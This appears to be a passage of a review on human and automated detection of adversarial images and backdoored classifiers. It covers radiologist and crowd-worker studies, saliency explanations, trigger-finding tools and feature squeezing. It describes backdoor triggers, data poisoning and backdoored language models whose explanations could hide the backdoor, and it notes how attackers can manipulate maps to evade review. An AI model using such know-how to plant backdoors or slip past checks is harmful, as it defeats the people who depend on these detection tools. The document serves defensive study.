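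On average, the readers caught 46% of altered images before training and 49% afterwards, while the share of real images they did not accept rose from 17% to 22%. As a group, they did not get better at telling altered images from real ones. Reader 2 showed the clearest rise in general suspicion, catching 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also failing to accept 16 points more of the real ones. Her results were similar on a set of lower-resolution images, where the share of altered images she caught rose from 31% to 47% and the share of real ones she did not accept rose from 8% to 29%.

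Reader 3's results best support the training. Her d′ did not rise, but she had been so cautious at first that flagging more images raised her share of correct answers from 67% to 75%. Reader 5, the least experienced, caught far fewer altered images after the training than before.

Zhou and colleagues are more favourable, concluding that the training helped the other four readers with little or no downside. They argue that a false alarm may only mean a second look at the image. That is reasonable for Reader 3, but Reader 2 would send half of all genuine mammograms for checking. The study also had no group that did the last session without the training, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. Longer training with explanations might work better than this unguided session, which took each reader about half an hour or less.

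Some readers also rejected many real images. All 100 images in the second introductory session were real, but the readers did not know this, and Readers 2, 4 and 5 accepted only 60%, 60% and 53% of them. In the next session, which included altered images, Reader 4 accepted 94% of the real ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing fakes helped the readers to recognise genuine images. If so, false alarms could be especially common in ordinary practice, where radiologists would rarely see a fake.

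### Chest X-rays judged singly and in pairs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested radiologists on much newer fakes. The images were synthetic but not designed to mislead a diagnostic model, and the study included no such model. It therefore shows how well specialists recognise fabricated X-rays, but not how well they recognise adversarial attacks.

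The fakes came from two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. For each of 320 patients with a heart or lung condition, the researchers gave both generators the patient's age, sex and findings. Each generator made one X-ray from this text alone and another by adding the condition to a real, normal X-ray from a different person of the same sex and similar age.

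Four radiologists each judged all 1,280 synthetic and 320 real X-rays, one at a time. They caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images made from text but 34.0% of those made by editing a real X-ray. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tordjman and colleagues in which radiologists were only moderately good at telling ChatGPT-generated X-rays from real ones.

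In the second assessment, the researchers took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had missed and showed each one to the same radiologist beside a real X-ray of the same condition. The radiologist had to say which of the two was synthetic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The radiologists were right in 79.1% of pairs for the GPT model and 84.4% for the Gemini model. With the two generators combined, results differed widely between radiologists.

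| Radiologist (years of experience) | Edited X-rays caught singly | Missed X-rays identified in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20) | 43% | 98% |
| 2 (16) | 30% | 92% |
| 3 (13) | 51% | 71% |
| 4 (4) | 12% | 69% |

Some of this improvement came from the change in the question rather than from better vision. A radiologist who finds a single X-ray slightly odd may still call it real, but when one of two X-rays must be synthetic, a slight oddity is enough to decide between them.

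Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For a person with sensitivity d′, the expected share of correct choices in a pair is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. When the radiologists judged edited X-rays singly, their pooled d′ was about 0.91 for the GPT model and 1.12 for the Gemini model. If their sensitivity stayed the same, they would be expected to choose correctly in 74% and 79% of pairs, respectively.

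The actual results were about five points higher, even though the pairs contained only fakes that the radiologists had already missed, which were presumably harder to spot. The comparison therefore probably revealed something new, but much of the apparent gain came from knowing that one image in each pair was synthetic. The calculation pools four very different readers, so it can't separate the two effects precisely.

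The real X-ray in each pair came from a different patient than the X-ray that the generator had edited, so the radiologists could compare general qualities such as texture and noise but could not look for the exact change. Wang and colleagues suggest using such pairs for training and quality checks.

### Attacks that keep to the expected motion

People may also miss a large change if the result behaves as they expect. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) asked ten students to watch short videos of two simulated systems, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. Software controls each system using sensor readings, which the attacker falsifies. The students first watched the normal systems and then judged whether each new video showed the same system.

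The ten students flagged 81.4% and 83.3% of the videos with two older kinds of attack, but only 32.4% of those with an illusory attack. This was about the same as the 34.2% they flagged when there was no attack. An illusory attack keeps the sequence of false readings close to the system's normal behaviour. In its simplest form, the attacker gives a false starting position and calculates every later reading as if it were true. Ten people are too few to show that the two rates are equal, but the students flagged so many normal videos that they clearly could not detect subtle changes reliably.

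### Guessing the machine's label

Results were more encouraging in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018), which used 48 "fooling images", strange patterns that a classifier labels as familiar objects. One is a round golden blob that the classifier calls a bagel. The researchers told participants that a machine had labeled these pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to choose between the machine's label and a random one. Participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another experiment, participants saw altered handwritten digits and guessed which wrong digit the machine had reported, and 89% of them did better than chance.

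The results show that people can often see some resemblance between a picture and a label once they are given the label. Guessing the label is a different task from detecting an attack, however. Participants knew that the machine had given surprising answers to all the pictures, so the 74% is not a hit rate. There is also no false-alarm rate, because there were no clean images to wrongly flag.

Anyone can see that a fooling image is odd, but it is hard to work out how the classifier labeled it. With a bird photograph attacked at 8/255, most people notice the noise, but it may give them no idea which of 200 species the classifier will name. At 1/255, they would probably neither notice the noise nor guess the species. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture.

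Seeing a resemblance between an attacked picture and the model's wrong label might make detection harder in ordinary use. A person who sees both may find something in the picture that fits the label and accept the label.

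## Crowd workers shown explanations of attacked images

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, measured how often people accept the wrong label that an attack produces, with and without an explanation of the label. People accepted the label more often when they saw the explanation. Stock and Cisse count this as a benefit, but it seems more like a drawback for anyone trying to catch an attack.

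### The experiment

The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes and one official label per image. Stock and Cisse took 20 classes and attacked the images that ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, had labelled correctly. They applied the fast gradient sign method up to ten times in steps of 0.001, without aiming for any particular wrong label. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%.

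Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw each attacked image with its new label and answered yes or no to whether the label was relevant. Three days later, Stock and Cisse repeated the study but showed workers only the eight regions of each image that an explanation method called LIME had ranked highest for the new label. The delay was meant to stop people who took part twice from relying on memory.

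With whole images, workers agreed with 22.01% of the attacked labels. With only the eight regions, they agreed with 30.80%.

### How LIME chooses the regions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without access to its internals. The software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for a weight for each patch that makes this sum as small as possible:

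Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w · z′)²

Here z is one copy, and f(z) is the probability the classifier assigns to the label for that copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, and w is the list of weights. The factor π(z) makes copies that resemble the full image count for more. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight, which keeps the explanation short. Stock and Cisse used 1,000 copies per image.

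Suppose a classifier labels an attacked photograph of a jeep as an ambulance with a probability of 0.80. The photograph is divided into three patches, which show a red cross, the wheels and the sky. The probability is 0.30 with the cross greyed out, 0.70 with the wheels greyed out and 0.82 with the sky greyed out. Subtracting each of these from 0.80 gives weights of 0.50 for the cross, 0.10 for the wheels and −0.02 for the sky. A display of the two patches with the highest weights would show the cross and the wheels.

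LIME selects the patches of an image that favour the label. In an attacked image, a patch may rank highly because of noise that the worker cannot see. The choice of patches can also vary, because LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the image. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

### What the percentages count

Stock and Cisse also give a "rectified" error rate, which no longer counts a label as an error if at least four of the five workers accepted it. Rectifying lowered the error rate under attack from 92.04% to 76.78% for whole images and to 70.68% for explanations. The labels no longer counted as errors were 16.6% and 23.2% of all the errors, well below the reported agreement of 22.01% and 30.80%.

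Stock and Cisse do not explain the gap, but the two sets of figures probably have different denominators. The 92.04% includes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which they had no need to alter. The attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 77.31 − 7.96 = 69.35% of the images. Dividing the two drops by 69.35 gives 22.0% and 30.8%, which match the reported agreement. Both percentages are therefore most likely shares of the successfully attacked images, with four out of five workers needed for agreement.

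### Mitigation or more accepted errors

Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce an attack's effect on the user. They argue that a label that seems wrong for the whole image may refer to something in it. In one of their examples, the attack made the classifier label a jeep as an ambulance, and LIME picked out a red cross in the photograph. In another, the explanation revealed a tripod, although most workers had not accepted "tripod" as a label for the full image.

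Many ImageNet photographs show more than one thing. A picture labeled "airliner" also shows a wing, so "wing" is a reasonable answer even though it counts as an error. When Stock and Cisse tested the same classifier's mistakes on unattacked images, at least four of five workers accepted the label in about 58% of cases. Workers will have had equally good reason to accept some of the attacked labels.

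Other labels became plausible only because the workers could not see the rest of the image. Stock and Cisse say the explanations for "torch" and "honeycomb" created an ambiguous context. A user who accepts such a label has been misled by both the classifier, which was wrong, and the explanation, which hid the evidence against the label. Stock and Cisse do not report how much of the rise came from images like these and how much from images like the tripod.

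The tripod label is defensible, but it is still a problem for someone trying to catch attacks, because an attacker changed the classifier's answer and the user accepted the change. By this standard, the explanation raised the share of attacked labels that users accepted from just over a fifth to nearly a third.

However, the study did not measure whether workers could detect manipulation. Nobody asked them about it, and a worker could find "ambulance" relevant and still suspect that someone had altered the file. The workers also didn't judge any clean images, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

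The study also does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of hiding most of the image. It could have done so by showing a third group eight random regions and a fourth group the whole image with LIME's regions outlined. If agreement had risen as much with random regions, LIME's choice of regions would have made no difference. The results are a good reason not to show users the highlighted regions alone, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a saliency map placed beside the full image.

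Explanations can also make people more critical. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 people, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The snow plainly had nothing to do with the animal, whereas a red cross is a sensible reason to label an image "ambulance".

### Explanations beside the whole image

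Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 crowd workers full images with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Each person's 30 test images were a random mix of images the classifier got right, images it misclassified without an attack, and attacked images, and nobody told them which were attacked.

One group saw only the image, label and confidence. Two groups also saw a saliency map, made with GradCAM for one group and Extremal Perturbation for the other. Another group saw a map of the most prominent object, made by software that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

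On attacked ImageNet photographs, the group shown training images did best, rejecting the wrong label 75.07% of the time, about four points more often than the group shown only the confidence. They also accepted slightly more of the correct labels on ordinary images (89% against 86%), so they were not just more suspicious overall. Counting rejections of correct labels as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.9 for this group and 1.6 for the confidence-only group.

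The training images helped because people could compare them with the attacked image. When an attack made the classifier label a bee eater as a lorikeet, users could see that real lorikeets have different colours. A saliency map typically just highlighted the bird, as it would for a correct label.

The results were worse for dog breeds, which most people do not know well. On attacked dog photographs, people did best when they saw only the classifier's confidence, and adding a saliency map or training images tended to make them accept the wrong breed. For example, when the classifier called a collie a Shetland sheepdog, the training images showed dogs that looked almost the same. The results were much the same for unattacked dog photographs.

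| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| GradCAM map | 78% | 61% | 0.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 79% | 68% | 0.4 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 71% | 54% | 0.5 |
| Three training images | 80% | 67% | 0.4 |

The d′ values, calculated from the acceptance rates, hardly differ between groups, so the explanations mainly changed how readily people accepted labels. The group shown the map of the most prominent object caught the most errors, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the maps' poor quality, which made people reject labels in general.

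These results concern reliance, because people judged the label and not whether someone had altered the image. Some may have noticed the alteration anyway. Nguyen and colleagues assumed the noise was too faint to affect the answers, but they used an ε of 16/255 because weaker attacks mostly stopped working once the images were saved as JPEGs. That is twice the size at which participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey caught over 80% of attacks. Visible noise would probably have raised rejection in every group, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the 75.07% figure.

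### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

The most favourable evidence for saliency maps comes from Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. Their images were photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong without an attacker altering them. They asked 160 people to predict which of two labels the classifier had chosen. For these photographs, the options were the classifier's wrong label and the true one.

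Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label an image as they would. Folke and colleagues' coefficients imply that a typical participant would predict about 26% of the mistakes on these photographs without help and 49% with a saliency map. On images that the classifier got right, correct predictions would fall only from 97% to 95%. If each predicted mistake counts as a flag, d′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.6, so the maps helped people distinguish mistakes from correct classifications and did not just make them more suspicious. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps showed when the classifier was attending to strange features.

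Still, 49% is no better than choosing between the two labels at random. The task also differs from ordinary use, where the user sees the label and has to decide whether to believe it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) reported less encouraging results in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Participants learned from saliency maps about some of the features a network responds to, but the maps gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

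### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

More recent work has asked people whether they like the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) had 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision rate saliency maps for 20 images. Each image had maps from three classifiers: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training (training on attacked images), and one with adversarial training plus a step that smooths the network's internal signals.

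The students rated on a five-point scale whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Classifier | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

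"Adversarial" here describes how the classifiers were trained. Bhusal and colleagues do not report showing the students any attacked images. The students rated the maps without having to judge whether a label was right or an input was altered, so their ratings don't measure whether they could catch an attack.

The ratings did not follow accuracy on clean images either. The students reported more trust in the two classifiers that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They were responding to how the maps looked, and in their comments they called the maps from ordinary training noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. Their preference would still make sense if attacks were common, because adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to about 54%.

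In the *HIVE* experiments (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which involved nearly 1,000 people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues therefore added a harder task, in which people saw explanations for four predictions about the same image, without the class names, and had to pick the correct prediction. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The incorrect predictions were ordinary model errors, not the result of attacks, so an attacker who chose the images could presumably mislead people more.

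### Asking people to find the attack

Few studies have directly tested whether these interfaces help people catch manipulated outputs. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020), crowd workers judged whether images had been altered, seeing each image either alone or beside the clean original. They did little better than chance when the attack changed only the classifier's label, but much better when the attack also had to make the explanation agree with the new label.

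This suggests that explanations could help people indirectly. If software checks that a label and its explanation agree, an attacker has to manipulate both, which takes a larger change that people may be able to see. But the study tested how visible the attacks are, not whether reading an explanation helps people find them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on images and their saliency data in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, and reported good performance. But a program can learn small statistical differences between saliency maps that people may not be able to see.

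McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023). Their prototype shows an analyst cards, each with an image and a GradCAM map, and the analyst sorts them into "poisoned" and "benign". They planned to test which explanations help and how analysts compare with automatic detectors, but they reported no results. They also warned that attackers can manipulate the maps to hide an attack.

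No published study appears to have completed such a test. It would need to compare hit and false-alarm rates between two groups, one with the maps and one without. Both groups would judge clean and attacked images one at a time, with the whole image in view.

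## Analysts using an interactive tool to find classifiers with hidden triggers

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked people to detect manipulation in whole classifiers rather than single images. A person judging a classifier can try many inputs before deciding, instead of having only one altered photograph to examine.

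### How a backdoored classifier behaves

A backdoored classifier works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. It then returns a label the attacker chose in advance. Attackers commonly create the backdoor through data poisoning, so researchers also call these classifiers "poisoned". "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built twelve backdoors into one image classifier. When a photograph had a smiley-face patch on it, the classifier labeled it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. Another trigger, a green star, worked only on photographs of wallets, which the classifier then labeled "orangutan". The backdoors lowered accuracy on clean test photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, which a buyer would probably not notice.

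A trigger can be plainly visible and works on many images, unlike the changes in most adversarial examples. The attacker has also changed the model itself, so a defender can look for the backdoor before anyone uses the trigger.

Such a check matters most to organisations that use models trained by others. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models that developers rely on. Their paper is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. TrojAI also supplied the classifiers for Sun and colleagues' user study.

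### Fifty classifiers to judge

Sun and colleagues describe the user study in the October 2021 revision of their paper. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, first saw ten classifiers labelled as clean or poisoned. They then judged 50 more without labels.

One of the three groups used saliency maps. The other two used an interactive tool that generates adversarial images and shows the class the classifier predicts for them. The tool attacked the classifier directly for one of these groups and a smoothed version of it for the other. Attacking the smoothed version produces images that are easier for people to interpret.

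| What the group used | Average share of correct judgements | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with smoothed adversarial images | 89% | 2.5 |
| Tool with ordinary adversarial images | 68% | 0.9 |
| Saliency maps | 52% | 0.1 |

The d′ values are based on the assumption that people made errors at the same rate on clean and poisoned classifiers. Sun and colleagues do not give separate hit and false-alarm rates or say how many of the 50 classifiers were poisoned. If half were, a group could reach 68% by judging 17 of each kind correctly. A much more suspicious group could get the same score by flagging all 25 poisoned classifiers and 16 of the 25 clean ones.

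The saliency group did about as well as random guessing. One likely reason is that a saliency map only marks parts of the image it is given, so it cannot show a trigger when the image is clean. Casper and colleagues make the same point about any tool that depends on existing data. They then tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, with the trigger already in the image, and measured how closely each map matched the trigger's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines.

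### Why smoothing makes the images readable

The ordinary attack follows the gradient, much of which depends on exact pixel values. The resulting image often looks like the original with faint static added. People can learn little from this static, whether the classifier is clean or poisoned.

Smoothing replaces the classifier's output on one image with its average output on many noisy copies:

f̄(x) = average of f(x + δ) over random noise δ

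f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives a label for image x, and δ is a random change to every pixel, drawn anew for each noisy copy of the image. The gradient of f̄ is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies. Suppose that at one pixel the gradients for four copies are +0.9, −0.8, +0.7 and −0.6, and at another they are +0.3, +0.4, +0.2 and +0.3. The first pixel's gradient is three times as large as the second's on the first copy, but its average over all four is only 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the second. An attack on the smoothed classifier therefore concentrates on changes that still work when the noise varies, and these tend to be larger features such as an area of colour or a shape.

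Training a poisoned classifier ties the trigger firmly to the attacker's label. An attack that pushes images towards that label can therefore produce patches that resemble the trigger, even though the analyst has never seen it. A clean classifier has no planted pattern for the attack to bring out.

Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, which would make the average unreliable. Sun and colleagues therefore use denoised smoothing, in which a separate program cleans each noisy copy before classification. The analyst can then smooth a suspect classifier without retraining it and possibly changing the behaviour under inspection.

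### What the three groups can and cannot show

The two tool groups differed only in the kind of image they saw. Both could generate attacks and see the predicted class, but the group that saw smoothed images scored 21 points higher. The 37-point gap between that group and the saliency group has more than one possible cause, because the saliency group saw a different kind of picture and also lacked a tool for attacking the classifier. A fairer comparison would have given the saliency group an equally interactive tool that showed saliency maps of the attacked images.

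With five people per group, one or two unusually good analysts could shift an average considerably. Sun and colleagues report group averages but no measure of spread, so readers cannot check whether this happened. The 21-point gap would be statistically significant on a standard t-test if individual scores within each group had a standard deviation below about 14 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 7 points over 50 judgements, and differences in skill, which can be large, would add to that. In the 2026 X-ray study, the rates at which the four radiologists caught edited images had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The advantage of smoothed images is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

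The study also doesn't test whether showing confidence helps. Sun and colleagues describe the tool as showing the predicted class and do not mention a probability. The 89% result supports giving analysts readable attacks to look at, but not paired confidence bars like those in AdvEx. A fourth group that saw the same smoothed images with a confidence shift beside each one would have tested whether the confidence numbers improve detection.

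The participants had practised on labelled examples, so they knew what to look for. They might do worse if an attacker used a different kind of trigger. According to XAITK's *Explainable poisoned classifier identification*, a web page about the tool, the approach is mostly limited to backdoors triggered by a patch. A backdoor triggered by a change of style across the whole image could leave no distinct patch for an analyst to find. According to the same page, users can also add their own patches and see how the predictions change. This lets them check a suspicion, because a backdoor is much more likely if a patch copied from an adversarial image makes the classifier give many unrelated photographs the same label.

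Some clean classifiers may fail this check too. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass. An analyst who flagged a classifier for such a shortcut would be wrong to think someone had tampered with it, but an attacker could still exploit the shortcut. That risk may matter more than tampering to someone deciding whether to use the classifier.

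As with the phishing samples, most flags would be wrong if poisoned classifiers were rare. If 10 in 1,000 classifiers were poisoned and analysts correctly judged 89% of both poisoned and clean classifiers, only about one flag in 13 would be correct. The tool would still be useful for choosing which classifiers to examine more closely.

### Naming the trigger from a set of pictures

Casper and colleagues tested many more people, but on a different task. Their 1,000 participants saw pictures that software had generated from the classifier with twelve backdoors, and chose the trigger for each backdoor from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups of 100 people saw pictures from one method each, and a tenth group saw pictures from all nine.

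No single method got people above 50% on average. Two of the best methods build the attack with an image generator, which pushes the result towards recognisable objects and textures. Another starts from such an attack and then searches a collection of real images for those that the classifier represents most similarly. Like smoothing, these methods steer the attack towards features that people can recognise, so their success fits Sun and colleagues' result.

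None of the methods reliably helped people find triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as by giving it the texture of jellybeans. Combining all nine methods gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted backdoors may be easier to find than ordinary faults, because training creates a strong link between the trigger and the label.

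These scores are lower than the 89% in the smaller study, but the two tasks are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues' participants chose a trigger from a list and never had to decide whether a classifier was clean. They also saw a fixed set of pictures, while Sun and colleagues' participants could explore. An analyst might notice that something is wrong with a classifier without identifying the trigger, or might pick the right trigger from a list after missing it in an open search. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) continued with the same kind of task, asking entrants for pictures or captions that would help crowd workers identify the twelve known triggers.

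### Sorting poisoned images with GradCAM

Analysts can also look for a backdoor in the images, as users do with the 2023 card-sorting prototype by McCoppin and colleagues, which uses GradCAM to produce its saliency maps.

GradCAM works on one of the network's later layers, which holds a set of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly a certain feature appears at each place in the image. The method first gives every grid a weight, which is the average effect that a small increase in its values would have on the score for the chosen label. It then combines the grids:

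map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Each A is a grid, and each w is its weight. Suppose the label is "dog" and two grids respond to fur and grass, with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. A place with a fur value of 5 and a grass value of 1 gets 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8, so it stands out on the map. A place with no fur and a grass value of 4 gets −0.8, which the method sets to zero. The software then enlarges the map to cover the image.

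If the highlighted area on a photograph of a dog is a small sticker in the corner, the user has good reason to suspect a trigger. But the grids are coarse, so the map may show only roughly which part of the image influenced the classifier's prediction. The map also doesn't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary error, so the user has to judge which it is.

Among the questions that McCoppin and colleagues left unanswered are whether more robust explanations improve people's performance and which attacks are really invisible.

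As users sort the images, the prototype also uses their answers to update an automatic detector. This could save work if the answers are mostly right, but if users consistently miss one kind of attack, the detector may learn to miss it too. A manipulated map could make users miss an attack. In one example from McCoppin and colleagues, the map hides the attacker's target class. They suggest comparing the maps with models of where people look in an image, since a disagreement could point to manipulation, but they add that attackers can fool those models too.

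In a test reported in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people without an interactive tool tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They did no better than chance, even though they had learned the typical signs of a trigger.

### Backdoors in language models

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. The software works backwards from the model to the pattern that activates the backdoor. Sun and colleagues' tool works in much the same way, but needs a person to interpret the pictures. A human analyst would be worth the extra time only if they caught something this software misses.

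Large language models are harder to inspect in this way. A trigger might be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs. Averaging over slightly noisy copies also has no direct equivalent for text.

One alternative is to examine the reasons a model gives for its labels. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies whether these explanations can reveal a backdoor in a language model classifier. It describes an earlier method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model for its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the final answer. If a classifier labels a film review positive but gives only complaints as reasons, the mismatch is a warning sign. An analyst could read the same reasons, but a backdoored model might produce a plausible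 argument for the wrong label, leaving no mismatch to find.

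## Feature squeezing: measuring a confidence shift without the clean original

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a simplified copy of the received image in place of the missing clean original. The software runs the classifier on the received image and the copy, and raises an alert if the outputs differ too much. This works only if simplifying the image disrupts the attack. For example, reducing the number of colours in a photograph of a cat should destroy a faint attack but leave the cat recognisable.

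### How the software scores an image

Colour-depth reduction, one of three ways Xu and colleagues simplify images, rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a few values. For a depth of b bits, the software multiplies the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 2ᵇ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ᵇ − 1. With 3 bits, the multiplier is 7. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.30 to 0.33, the products are 2.10 and 2.31, which both round to 2, so the change disappears. A change from 0.35 to 0.36 survives and grows to about 0.14, because 2.45 rounds to 2 and 2.52 rounds to 3.

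Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If an attacker turns one pixel white in a dark area, the median is still dark, so the white dot disappears. Non-local smoothing finds similar patches over a wider area and averages them, which tends to cancel noise.

Colour-depth reduction suits attacks that change many pixels slightly, while median smoothing suits those that change a few pixels heavily. A defender rarely knows which to expect, so the software combines several simplifications:

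1. Run the classifier on the received image and record the class probabilities.
2. Make a copy with each simplification and run the classifier on every copy.
3. Calculate the L1 distance between the received image's probabilities and those of each copy, and keep the largest.
4. Raise an alert if this score exceeds a threshold.

Take the attacked cat photograph from the first section, which the model labelled "dog". The probabilities for the two copies are invented.

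| Version | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | L1 distance from received image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 | |
| Fewer colours | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Smoothed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.52 |

The score is 1.52, close to the true shift of about 1.59 between the clean and attacked photographs, so the smoothed copy is a good substitute for the missing original here. Because the score compares probabilities, it could in principle also pick up an attack that changes the confidence but not the label.

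Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so the defender doesn't need examples of attacks. They chose a value that no more than 5% of the clean images exceed. The thresholds were 0.0029 for handwritten digits, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet.

Half the L1 distance is the total probability that moves between labels. On CIFAR-10, about 57 percentage points must move before the software raises an alert, so a person could see a 50-point shift without an alert. On digits, a shift of 0.15 points is enough, though the two sets of confidence bars would look identical. A display of the bars would therefore also need to show how unusual the shift is for a clean image of the same kind.

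### Detection rates in the original tests

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector. The hit rates below cover only attacks that fooled the classifier, and the d′ values are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Images | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
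| Handwritten digits | 98.15% | 3.98% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% | 2.5 |

The ImageNet false-alarm rate exceeds the 5% target because the researchers set the threshold on half of the images and tested it on the other half.

The hit rates are averages over as many as eleven attacks, and detection varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of images from the most advanced attacks, which search for very small changes. It caught 55% of images from an attack that repeats small gradient steps and 21% from the fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that these older attacks make changes too large for the simplifications to undo. A learner using the fast gradient sign method in AdvEx would probably get past this detector most of the time.

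False alarms occur when simplification removes detail that the classifier needs. The median smoothing that worked best on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on attacked images from 2% to 77% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is attacked, and the detector flags 85% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 85 of the 100 attacked inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 85 of its 5,080 alerts, about 1.7%, would be correct.

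The same detector looks very different at other rates of attack.

| Share of inputs attacked | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% |

The top row matches the balanced mix in the original tests. Someone who tried the detector in a laboratory would learn to trust its alerts, but that trust would be misplaced in a service where attacks are rare.

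If a person spends 30 seconds checking each alert, the 5,080 alerts take about 42 hours, or half an hour for each attacked input among them. The other 15 attacked inputs never reach the reviewer. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 98% of the time, which gives reviewers little reason to keep checking carefully.

Careful checking helps, but the reviewer also makes mistakes. If they recognise half of the attacked inputs and wrongly confirm 10% of the clean ones, they will confirm about 43 attacks and 500 clean inputs. Only 8% of the confirmed alerts are then right, and more than half of the attacks have got through. (This assumes that the person and the software make unrelated errors. If the clean images that trigger alerts also look odd to people, the result will be worse.)

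Xu and colleagues note that a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks because most real inputs are harmless, so they limited false alarms instead of maximising accuracy. A stricter threshold makes alerts only modestly more reliable. When they lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the hit rate fell to about 62%. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, just under 5% of alerts would be correct.

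Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend that researchers report at least the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That makes detectors easier to compare, but a 1% false-alarm rate is still lenient for a service where attacks are rare. In the example, a detector with an 85% hit rate could flag only about 1 clean input in 1,200 if half of its alerts were to be right.

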